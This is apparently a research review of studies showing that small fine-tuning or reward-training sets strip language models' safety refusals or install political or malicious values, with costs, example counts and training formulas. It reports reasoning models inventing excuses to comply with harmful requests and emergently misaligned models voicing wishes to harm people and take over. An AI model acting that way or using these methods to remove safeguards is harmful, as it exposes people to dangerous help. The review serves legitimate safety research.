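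Other groups reached similar results in the same autumn. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 100 examples and about an hour on one graphics processor to alter eight open-weight models from five organisations, all with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The original models answered between 0% and 25.5% of the harmful test questions, and the altered ones answered at least 98%. All 200 questions came from three categories excluded from the training data. The training was entirely in English, yet an altered Llama-2 model also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

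Two overlapping teams showed that the method worked on larger models. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, undid the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same to the largest version by training a low-rank adapter on a single graphics processor, also for less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered model refused five. Lermen and colleagues withheld their training data to prevent misuse, so their result is better evidence about cost and model size than about how many examples are needed.

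GPT-4 was the most capable model in this group of studies. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained it through OpenAI's service on 340 examples with answers written by a weaker model. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of 59 test requests before the training and to 56 after it. The researchers estimated the total cost at under $245, of which more than half went to collecting the requests and about $63 to training. OpenAI added filters when it learned of the results, but the same training examples still got through.

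The researchers in this study also tried 16 more complex and potentially more dangerous requests. The altered model still refused six of them, including requests for help with weapons. It complied only after further manipulation in conversation, which did not work on the original GPT-4. Training on generic harmful requests weakened the model's refusals on unfamiliar subjects but did not remove them all.

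Costs fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in five minutes for less than $0.50, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes. Lermen and colleagues' $200 budget had also covered generating the training data, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the computing cost had become trivial. The training also has to be done only once, because the result fits in a file of under 100 megabytes that others can add to their own copies of the model.

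### Sixty-four requests and no answers

In all these studies somebody, or some other model, had to supply the harmful answers. Reward training removes that requirement, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, showed with an algorithm that developers commonly use to improve mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to each request, and a second model scores them. The algorithm then compares each answer's score r with the scores of the whole group:

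Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. Suppose one answer in a group of four scores 1 and the other three score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the first answer and about −0.6 for the others. A developer would give the high scores to correct or safe answers, but the arithmetic is the same when they go to answers that comply with harmful requests, as they did in Liu and colleagues' work.

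The team applied this reward training to five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 64 harmful requests from 16 categories. Afterwards, an average of 96% of the models' answers to 820 other requests got the maximum harmfulness score. For comparison, the team trained the same models to imitate harmful answers to the same 64 requests. On the harder of the two test sets, harmfulness rates were 75% to 83% after imitation training and 90% to 96% after reward training. Models trained by imitation often still gave disclaimers or avoided a direct answer, while those trained by reward treated harmful requests as routine questions.

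With fewer requests the method still worked well on a Llama 3 model, whose harmfulness rate had started at 1.8%.

| Requests used in training | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% |
| 20 | 91.4% |
| 43 | 93.9% |
| 64 | 96.9% |
| 314 | 98.2% |

Qwen3, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, was more resistant. When its reasoning was switched on, the basic version of the training reached only 70%, but more elaborate versions reached 84% and then 94%. The researchers concluded that written reasoning still has some value as a defence, though evidently not enough to stop a persistent attacker.

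Liu and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse, keeping the 64 requests but giving the high scores to refusals. One of their five models, a DeepSeek reasoning model, had never had dedicated safety training, and its harmfulness rate fell from 29% to 0.4%, with some loss of usefulness. This shows that the same small dataset and algorithm can push a model toward or away from refusing, depending only on the scores.

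But when the team tried to use the reversed scores to repair the Llama 3 model they had altered, its harmfulness rate barely moved, from 96.9% to 96.5%, and its usefulness score fell from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10. They take this as a sign that safety training is superficial and cannot be restored once broken. However, the repair may have failed because of the algorithm's formula. If a model complies every time, all its answers score about the same, and the algorithm has almost nothing to reinforce. Training on written refusals would not have this problem, so the experiment does not show that the damage was irreparable.

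### One mild request

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained each of 15 open-weight models on a single request. The models came from six families and had 7 to 20 billion parameters. The request was relatively mild, with no mention of violence, illegal activity or explicit content, and the researchers supplied no answer. As in Liu and colleagues' work, a second model scored each model's answers, giving higher scores to those that carried out the request directly and in detail.

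The effect spread far beyond the subject of that request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 13% of the requests in a benchmark of 44 categories before training and 93% after. Even in the categories where it still refused most often, it complied with 60%. The original model had already answered many requests in less alarming categories, such as medical and financial advice, but had refused every request in more alarming ones, such as terrorism and violent crime.

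Although training used only one request, it drew on far more information than that request contains, because the model wrote many answers to it and the scoring model judged each one. The method reduces the work a person has to do, since the scoring model supplies the knowledge of what a harmful answer looks like. Anyone using the method therefore needs access to a model that can judge harmful answers and will do so without refusing.

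Russinovich and colleagues compared their method with two older ones that alter a model's internals without fine-tuning. They scored each method by multiplying its attack success rate by the share of the model's original usefulness that remained, so damaging the model lowered the score. Their method averaged 79% when trained on one request and 81% when trained on a larger set. The two older methods averaged 69% and 58%.

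The researchers also applied the method to a safety-trained image generator. After training on 200 requests for sexual images, it produced harmful images for nearly 90% of test requests of that kind, up from 56%. Here, however, the effect carried over only weakly to violent or disturbing images. They suggest that a language model already has the relevant abilities from pretraining and only needs to stop refusing, whereas the image generator may have had to learn some of the missing content.

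Another test bears on whether removing refusals also changes a model's values. The team asked a Gemma model to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after training. Its average rating fell from 8.0 to 6.0, and 93 of the requests got a lower rating. Reblitz-Richardson, by contrast, had found that deleting the refusal pattern from OLMo-3 left its moral judgment almost unchanged. Reward training may thus change a model's moral judgment more than deletion does, although the experiments used different models and measures. After training on one request, the Gemma model had moved toward the opposite values but had hardly adopted them, since it still rated harmful requests at 6 out of 9 on average.

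### No harmful examples at all

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 on a dataset of questions about images. These datasets contain thousands of examples, and harmfulness rates rose in every case.

| Model and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
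| GPT-3.5 Turbo, first instruction set | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, second instruction set | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, first instruction set | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, second instruction set | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, image questions | 0% | 18.8% |

The rates before training differ because the researchers used each dataset's usual system prompt. The increases are uneven and much smaller than those from ten harmful examples. The models complied most consistently with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers may have covered these subjects less thoroughly in safety training, or that the pattern may come from the pretraining text.

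The losses can be much larger in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) examined nine such models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All nine began as safety-trained chat models and then received further training in areas such as mathematics and programming. In a test of 313 harmful requests, under 5% succeeded against the original chat models, compared with 60% to 95% against the reasoning models. One series of reasoning models had been trained on only about a thousand reasoning examples, a dataset the size of LIMA's.

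The models' written reasoning provides part of the explanation. They often identified a request as harmful and then produced an excuse for helping, for instance that the user might be a security professional or that the question might be hypothetical. Such excuses appeared in between 20% and 60% of the harmful responses. The models produced them unprompted, and Yong and Bach found none of the typical phrases in the training data of the one series they checked. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether the requests were safe, they correctly classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe, which shows that these models could still recognise harmful requests even though they no longer reliably refused them.

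These percentages are not comparable with Qi and colleagues' figures, because Yong and Bach counted any answer scoring 2 or more on a scale of 1 to 5 as harmful, while Qi and colleagues counted only those scoring 5. Yong and Bach's lower threshold must account for some of the apparent gap between reasoning training and ordinary instruction data, but a rise from under 5% to at least 60% on the same measure is still large.

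Yong and Bach also found that adding 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training data produced a model that refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. A conscientious developer who knows about this accidental damage and tests for it can therefore avoid most of it, but the added examples don't stop people who want to remove the refusals.

### How far to trust the success rates

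Most of the figures above come from one language model grading another, and such judges can be badly wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 answers. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they considerably overstated how often attacks succeeded. One reason is that strangely worded prompts can produce garbled text that the judges have not learned to assess. This should matter less for a fine-tuned model, which receives a plain question and usually replies in normal prose.

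People read the output in several of these studies and found similar results. Two annotators judged 76% of the answers from Yang and colleagues' altered Llama-2 model to be extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful. In Zhan and colleagues' study, a researcher graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, although partly harmful answers also counted as successes. Lermen and colleagues had someone read all 886 of their large model's responses to look for refusals that an automatic search had missed.

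The basic result also holds under different judges. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) used eight evaluators to compare two attacks, one that deletes a model's internal refusal pattern and one that only manipulates the prompt. All eight found the deletion far more effective, but their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. They were also unreliable at measuring smaller differences. Human labels showed almost no difference between two Llama models under the prompt attack, while one evaluator rated the older model as more vulnerable and another the newer. The evaluator that rated the newer model as more vulnerable had counted 34 harmless responses as harmful, 32 of which appear to have been refusals. A jump from 2% to 90% is therefore good evidence that a model has lost its refusals, but a difference of a few points between two models or methods means little.

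A harder problem is that a model can comply without giving competent help. Under Qi and colleagues' grading rules, an answer gets a 5 if it does what the user asked without regard to the usage policy, so confident but useless instructions could qualify. Russinovich and colleagues' altered gpt-oss-20b complied with 93% of requests on the 44-category benchmark but scored only 46% on another benchmark designed to discount empty answers. The two benchmarks contain different requests, which may account for part of the gap. The original model scored zero on the stricter benchmark, so the training certainly had an effect, but the share of harmful requests that get useful answers may be closer to half than to nine tenths.

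### Do the altered models still work?

Removing a model's refusals is less worrying if the model also becomes less capable, but only some models do. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, training models to imitate 64 harmful examples lowered a Llama 3 model's average accuracy on classification and mathematics tests from 78% to 66%, and a Llama 3.1 model's from 81% to 67%. Two Qwen models lost no accuracy, and the DeepSeek model improved.

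Reward training did less damage to accuracy. The Llama 3 model became slightly more accurate, at 81%, although Llama 3.1 still fell to 75%. Liu and colleagues argue that reward training adjusts answers the model could already have written, whereas imitation makes it fit a few texts from elsewhere. Russinovich and colleagues likewise report that their models typically stayed within a few percent of their original usefulness. Some individual scores fell further, though. After training on the single request, gpt-oss-20b improved slightly on general knowledge and mathematics but fell from 0.69 to 0.59 on a test of following instructions precisely.

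The older studies found less damage from imitation than Liu and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues' altered models had almost the same average scores on six tests as the originals, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 dropping from 55.8 to 55.1. GPT-4 dropped from 82.0% to 81.3% on a broad test of knowledge, and from 85.1% to 82.1% on a test of common sense. Loss of ability therefore seems to come more from clumsy training than from removing refusals itself. But these are all general tests, and a model that scores well on school mathematics may still be unable to give expert help with something dangerous.

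### Most of the models were small

Liu and colleagues tested only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones, and they say their findings may not hold at larger sizes. The largest model Russinovich and colleagues tested had 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. A larger model's safety training might be more robust, or even fewer examples might be enough to remove its refusals, as Solaiman and Dennison's results with GPT-3 would suggest.

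The existing evidence gives little reason to think size protects a model. Lermen and colleagues' method worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, ten times the size of the smallest version, and Zhan and colleagues' worked on GPT-4, the most capable model available when they wrote. Both used imitation, so they don't directly show whether reward training on a single request could alter a very large model. Both are also three years old, and none of the studies here covers an open-weight model on the scale of Kimi K2.5, which is many times larger than Llama 2.

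In FAR.AI's tests of Llama 3 models, described in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, larger models showed greater dangerous capabilities once the researchers had removed their safeguards. A small model may have little dangerous knowledge to offer even without refusals, so experiments on small models can show that safeguards are easy to remove while understating the danger of removing them from larger models.

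Microsoft says in its summary of the single-request experiments that it is not calling current alignment methods ineffective, since they reduce harmful output in many real deployments. All of these results are consistent with that, because refusals do restrain a model that users can't modify, and the experiments test what happens when someone trains the model further.

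## Installing political and harmful values with small training sets

Replacing a model's values should change its ordinary conversations, including its answers about taxes, immigrants or a user's health. Most of the experiments after PALMS tried to shift finished chat models, which already leaned one way on many subjects.

### Left and right answers to the same questions

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested how easily fine-tuning can shift a model's political leaning. Starting from Pew Research Center survey questions, they had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six subjects: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 then wrote two answers to each question, one left-leaning and one right-leaning by US standards. Each answer was under 100 words and did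 not name its leaning.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 answers with one leaning on one subject, and then tested the models on all six. GPT-4 labelled every test answer as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning, which gives a bias score:

S = (share of right-leaning answers) − (share of left-leaning answers)

S is −1 if every answer leans left and 1 if every answer leans right. On the economy, 87.0% of the original GPT-3.5's answers leaned left and 9.1% leaned right, so S was 0.091 − 0.870, or −0.78. After training on right-leaning answers about race, 5.1% leaned left and 89.3% leaned right, so S rose to +0.84, a change of 1.62 out of a possible 2. The training set contained nothing about the economy, because the researchers had removed every question that touched on any of the other five subjects. The same training moved GPT-3.5 on those subjects as follows.

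| Subject tested | Score before | Score after right-leaning training on race |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | +0.83 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.78 | +0.84 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.85 | +0.45 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | +0.78 |
| Science | −0.52 | +0.35 |

Llama-2's answers shifted less, and not always in the intended direction. Training it on right-leaning examples about immigration moved its answers about crime and guns slightly to the left, from −0.06 to −0.25.

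To find out how little data was enough, the researchers trained Llama-2 on smaller sets of answers about gender and sexuality. A hundred left-leaning answers pushed its scores on race and the economy close to −1 and its score on immigration to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers moved it well to the right on race and the economy but hardly at all on immigration, where it had started near neutral. When the researchers mixed 1,000 political answers into 52,000 general-purpose ones, the model's leaning still shifted substantially, though the political answers were only about 2% of the data. These tests cover one small model and one training subject.

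They are also a poor guide to whether left-wing or right-wing views are easier to install, because the right-leaning training set was milder. When GPT-4 labelled its own training answers on gender and sexuality, it classed 98% of the answers meant to be left-leaning as left-leaning, but only 43% of those meant to be right-leaning as right-leaning, and called most of the rest neutral.

GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so its grades might have reflected its own phrasing. To check this, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of three human annotators, who agreed with it fairly well (about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also gave the models the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a popular online test, and had Claude 3 Sonnet grade the answers. Right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 to the right by 0.63 to 0.89,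 depending on the subject, but Llama-2 by only 0.03 to 0.34. The shift in GPT-3.5 therefore doesn't depend on the judge, but the evidence for a rightward shift in Llama-2 is much weaker.

A bigger reservation is that the main test questions told the model to give an answer reflecting a distinct political ideology, which could be left, right or neutral. Training may have changed which ideology the model picks when it has to pick one, without changing how political its answers are without that instruction.

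Models can also learn finer distinctions than left and right. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned three small open-weight models towards five positions in US politics. For example, a model on the progressive left should demand an immediate ban on fossil fuels, while one on the ordinary left should prefer a transition over a decade. The researchers placed politicians on this spectrum by whose bills they had co-sponsored, and used their public statements as training material. They trained each model first towards the broad left or right, then towards the exact position. Fine-tuning made the models much better at representing the separate positions, and telling a model in the prompt which ideology to adopt added little. The raw material was 250,760 statements by 447 politicians, so the study shows how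 precisely someone can set a model's political position but offers little evidence of how few examples that takes.

### Two hundred respectable answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used training data that would be much harder for a screener to object to than partisan answers about guns or race. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had a stronger model answer each from the right, from the left and in a balanced way. All the answers were in dry academic prose, kept to economics, made factually defensible claims and passed automated moderation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. They also made sets of 50 to 150 examples about musical taste, food safety, business finance, personnel policy and dietary supplements.

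Their first measure, breadth, asks how many unrelated subjects a model's leaning spreads to. An AI judge gave each answer a score s between 0 (right) and 1 (left), and the shift on question p along dimension k is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

where s̄ is the average over repeated answers. A negative shift is a move to the right. The researchers averaged the shifts within each category of questions and counted a category as affected if the average differed significantly from zero.

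Both models fine-tuned on slanted economics answers shifted in the expected direction in all ten ideological categories, which included criminal justice, medicine, education and history before 1900. The mean shift was −0.19 for the right-leaning model and +0.17 for the left-leaning one. Their answers on everyday matters such as holidays and food also shifted, but those about hobbies and games barely changed, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the effect. Fine-tuning on balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right, by 0.11 on criminal justice, so some of the right-leaning model's shift there did not come from the slant of its training data.

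The second measure, amplification, compares fine-tuning with simply showing the original model five of the training examples in its prompt and telling it to keep to the same values on all topics:

amplification = Δ(fine-tuned model) − Δ(prompted model)

On new economics questions, prompting had most of the effect of fine-tuning. The two methods differed more on other topics, but mainly for right-leaning answers. On criminal justice, fine-tuning on right-leaning answers shifted the model by −0.28 and prompting with them shifted it by +0.07, so the amplification, or difference between the two, was −0.35. For left-leaning answers, the shifts were +0.19 and +0.18, an amplification of only 0.01. With five examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 would take on left-leaning views across many subjects without any change to its weights.

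Graham and colleagues also asked each model eight open questions seeking its opinion of a named group or topic, such as immigrants or gay marriage. They sampled 20 answers to each question and had an AI judge decide whether each answer was extreme.

| Training data | Examples | Extreme answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0 | 0% |
| Balanced economics | 200 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 1% |
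| Right-leaning economics, academic prose | 200 | 28% |
| Right-leaning economics, chat style | 200 | 2% |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | 8% |
| Conservative musical taste | 100 | 51% |
| Pseudoscientific food safety | 100 | 69% |

The right-leaning economics model produced unsolicited pseudoscience about race and heredity that appeared nowhere in its training data. The 28% rate comes from only eight questions, so its confidence interval is wide (7% to 48%), and the rate on individual questions ranged from zero on two of them to 70% on the worst. When the researchers rephrased the same right-leaning content in the usual tone of a chat assistant, the rate fell to 2%. The academic voice evidently caused much of the effect, perhaps because the model associates it with a certain kind of writer.

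The eight questions were also better suited to detecting bigotry than revolutionary views, so the left-leaning model's 1% doesn't show that left-leaning data is harmless. In a separate test, the researchers used 85 prompts that pushed for hard-left views, such as support for political violence. On a scale from 0 to 1, extremity rose from 0.11 in the original model to 0.37 in the left-leaning one. A matching set of hard-right prompts was less informative, because the right-leaning and balanced economics models both scored 0.28, compared with 0.09 for the original. Almost any fine-tuning on economics seems to make the model less resistant to prompts that already supply an extreme opinion.

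The training did not measurably reduce the economics models' abilities. The original GPT-4.1 solved 94.6% of a standard set of school mathematics problems, the right-leaning economics model 94.1% and the left-leaning one 94.5%. A developer who checked the general performance of either slanted model would find nothing wrong. Of all the models, only the one trained on pseudoscience got noticeably worse, losing 16 points.

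The open-weight replication is weaker. The researchers trained Gemma-3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on the same files. Left-leaning economics shifted it by +0.09 and right-leaning economics by −0.04, but the balanced set shifted it by −0.06, further to the right than the right-leaning answers did. On this measure, the right-leaning slant had no visible effect of its own. A second test, which forced the model to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing option, distinguished the right-leaning set from the balanced one. The original Gemma chose the left-wing option 39% of the time, compared with 32% after balanced training, 21% after right-leaning training and 46% after left-leaning training. Sixteen training runs on one high-end processor took about 1.3 hours in total, or roughly five minutes each.

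Some of the training sets resemble what an ordinary firm might use. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty answers in the style of a diversity-focused personnel consultant shifted it to the left on unrelated subjects, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. Sixty-two answers on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts had around three quarters of the effect of the corresponding economics set. A firm could therefore make a model partisan by accident, and someone doing so deliberately could pass the training data off as routine business documents.

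One of the food-safety sets contained accurate information rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. The researchers tested the resulting model on 40 prompts in which a user described a delusion or a dangerous plan, such as giving up a necessary medicine. The model's score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and in one case it sympathised with a delusion that the original model had firmly corrected. Checking the training data for factual errors would not have caught this.

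Diluting the data partly reduced the effect. When the researchers added one generic example for every economics example, the right-leaning model kept a significant shift in only two of the ten categories. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and remained affected in all ten. Chen and colleagues found that political answers still shifted Llama-2's political leaning when neutral ones outnumbered them about fifty to one. The two studies differ in almost every respect, but Chen and colleagues used five times as many political examples. They also told the model to take a political position, which may have exposed a leaning too slight to appear otherwise.

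### Malice as a side effect

In the political studies, the training data favoured the opinions that the models later expressed. Betley and colleagues reported a stranger result in 2025, in work later published in *Nature*. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, the model began to express a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world when asked about unrelated things. A control model trained on secure code did not. The effect they discovered is known as emergent misalignment.

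The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the best-known figure, a misalignment rate of 20%, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings on subjects such as deception, violence and obedience. A judge scored each completion from 0 to 10. Subtracting one copy's average from the other's removes any harm caused by training on code in general. One opening described the speaker being betrayed. DeepSeek-V3.1's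 secure-code copy had the speaker end the friendship, while its insecure-code copy had the speaker threaten the betrayer with a gun.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models did so in both training runs: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. Three others showed the effect in only one run. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), so experiments on small models could easily miss the problem.

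The misalignment also appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as it trained and looked for the last one that was not yet significantly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, this copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task, and in the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. They conclude that emergent misalignment results largely from training for too long, and that developers can avoid it by stopping early.

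Stopping early worked for code but not for medicine. All 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, and no saved copy had learned 90% of the task while staying aligned. The comparison is not quite fair, because several of the 240 sentence openings concern harm and human safety, and a model trained to give reckless medical advice will do badly on those. The effect was milder on a test of truthfulness, which is further from the training material. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and stopping early usually prevented this.

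Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, are less hopeful that a model can learn the task without the harm. Working mostly with 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, they found that misalignment usually grew as a model's error on the narrow training data fell. They then trained one model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. On their larger sets of test questions, the biggest advantage was about four points out of 100. Financial advice is closer to medical advice than to code, because the harm lies in the content the model is learning to produce. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile than their titles suggest.

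The damage varied by question, and Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training. They also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-voted ones caused some. Good chemistry answers contain no malice for a model to learn, so part of what these tests measure must be the loss of earlier alignment. This is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the models that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most. A model that loses alignment this way has not necessarily gained a new set of values.

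Emergent misalignment is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests that a few examples can replace a model's values. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 coding examples, several times the upper limit for few-example alignment, and most of their open-weight models were unaffected. But their remedy, stopping training early, is meant for developers who want to keep the model's original values. Someone who wanted a malicious model would have no reason to stop early, and could write malicious answers and train on those instead of relying on a side effect.

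### Removing Chinese state censorship from DeepSeek-R1

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. According to *R1 1776*, the description Perplexity published with the new model, the purpose was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the original model answered sensitive questions with party-approved messages, so Perplexity was changing the positions the model took as well as getting it to answer.

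Perplexity made its version in the same way a company could make a covert propaganda model, though many people who would object to the propaganda model welcome Perplexity's. In both cases, a company that did not build the model dislikes the values its developer gave it, writes different answers, and trains the model to give them, without needing anyone's permission. One can defend Perplexity's version on the grounds that its answers are truer, and this is a strong defence of its answers about the events in Tiananmen Square in 1989. But that defence depends on the content of the training data, and the training procedure works the same way whether the answers are true or false. Any rule that stopped outsiders from changing an open-weight model's values would also have stopped Perplexity from making its version.

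Perplexity used far more than a few examples to retrain DeepSeek's R1. Human experts identified about 300 censored topics, according to the company's account in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, and the company built a classifier to find questions about them among its users' queries. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's censorship, reports that the resulting dataset contained 40,000 prompts in several languages. That is 40 times the size of LIMA's training set and 200 times that of Graham and colleagues' economics sets. Nobody has shown that Perplexity needed so many, but its model is not an example of replacing values with a few hundred answers. The Decoder says that finding accurate and well-reasoned answers to the prompts was among the company's biggest difficulties, and that the company has not disclosed where the answers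 came from.

Perplexity tested the resulting model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using human annotators and AI judges to estimate how often it evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer. The company reports that the censorship was gone and scores in mathematics and reasoning matched the original model's. Testing for evasion can't establish the company's claim that the new answers are unbiased, because a model can answer every question frankly and still favour one country's view of another.

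The change also proved fragile. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's model, both at its normal precision and with each weight rounded to 8 bits, a common way to save memory. The rounded version refused questions in ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen Square, while the normal version refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving customers the rounded version, although it had evaluated the normal one during development. If rounding the weights can bring the old behaviour back, training on 40,000 prompts had suppressed the censorship in that model without fully removing it.

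### Values or expressed opinions?

All these experiments record what a model writes. A person's values normally also show in what they do, how consistent their opinions are, and how firmly they hold them when circumstances change. There is less evidence on these aspects of a model's values.

Graham and colleagues provide the best evidence that the opinions fit together. Their GPT-4.1 models leaned the same way under quite different tests, so a quirk of the judge or of one question format could not explain the leaning. In the forced choice between left-wing and right-wing options, the model trained on left-leaning economics chose the left-wing option 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the balanced model and 23% for the right-leaning model.

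Other results from the same study suggest that the models learned something less coherent than an ideology. The researchers gave the models 1,506 questions from Pew surveys and compared their answers with those of American Democrats and Republicans. The original GPT-4.1 was slightly closer to the Democrats, by 0.047 on a similarity scale. Right-leaning economics training reduced the difference to 0.008, which put the model almost exactly midway between the parties, even though it had given extreme answers to more than a quarter of the open questions. The same model also scored 0.31 on the prompts that pushed for hard-left views, nearly as high as the left-leaning model, which is hard to reconcile with settled conservative views.

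Models trained on right-leaning material also became somewhat more likely to turn right at a fork in the road, and those trained on left-leaning material to turn left. Political views have no bearing on that choice, so part of what the training changed must be associations between words, although preferences between east and west did not change.

Evidence about how altered models act is even scarcer. Paschalides and colleagues came closest in the political studies by having their models vote on bills from the US Congress, but a simulated vote is still a written answer. None of these studies gave an altered model a job, such as sorting applications or moderating comments, and checked whether it treated people differently. The difference between writing and acting matters less for a chatbot, which only gives answers. If it encourages a user to stop taking insulin, the advice is just as dangerous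 whether or not the model has real convictions about medicine. The difference matters more for AI agents that act for people over many steps, because a slant that appears in essays may or may not affect their decisions.

Durability is the least studied of the three. Chen and colleagues and Graham and colleagues tested their models soon after training, and neither group trained them again on something else to see whether the new opinions lasted. They might not last, since compression alone made one version of Perplexity's model lose part of its training.

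## Why a few examples suffice, and whether all values are equally cheap to install

A few hundred example answers contain too little information to teach a model politics or medicine from scratch. The small-data results make sense only if the model could already behave in the new way and the examples made it more likely to do so. Some values might be easier to install this way than others, which matters for the claim that replacing a model's values takes as few examples as aligning it.

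*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* describes a small dataset, a small change to the weights and a well-chosen prompt as different ways of writing a short program that brings out an ability the model already has. Evidence from reward training also supports this view. A grader's scores carry far less information than written answers, yet Wang and colleagues made a reasoning model broadly misaligned by rewarding inaccurate advice. They take this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

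### The first few words of an answer

Each token a language model writes depends on those before it, so the opening of an answer strongly influences the rest. Qi, who led the ten-example experiments of 2023, later studied how much safety training depends on this effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma began their answers to about 96% of 330 harmful requests with one of a few stock refusal phrases.

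The researchers then made pretrained models, which had received no safety training, begin their answers with a refusal phrase. This cut the share of requests that received harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama-2, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to help, and the models had learned this pattern in pretraining.

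To see where safety training had changed the models, the team compared each chat model with its pretrained version at every position in a set of harmful answers. For a given position, the measure is

D = Σ_w p_chat(w) · log [ p_chat(w) / p_pretrained(w) ]

where the sum runs over every possible next token w, given the request and the part of the answer already written. D is zero if the two models make the same predictions. If only two tokens were possible, and the chat model gave the refusing one a probability of 0.9 while the pretrained model gave it 0.1, D would be about 1.8. In both model families D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have.

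Ordinary training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, and don't naturally write answers that give half the harmful instructions and then decline. In reward training, the grader scores the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the grader has little chance to penalise what would follow one.

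If safety depends mainly on the opening words of an answer, changing the probabilities of those words should be enough to remove it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the first tokens changed most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

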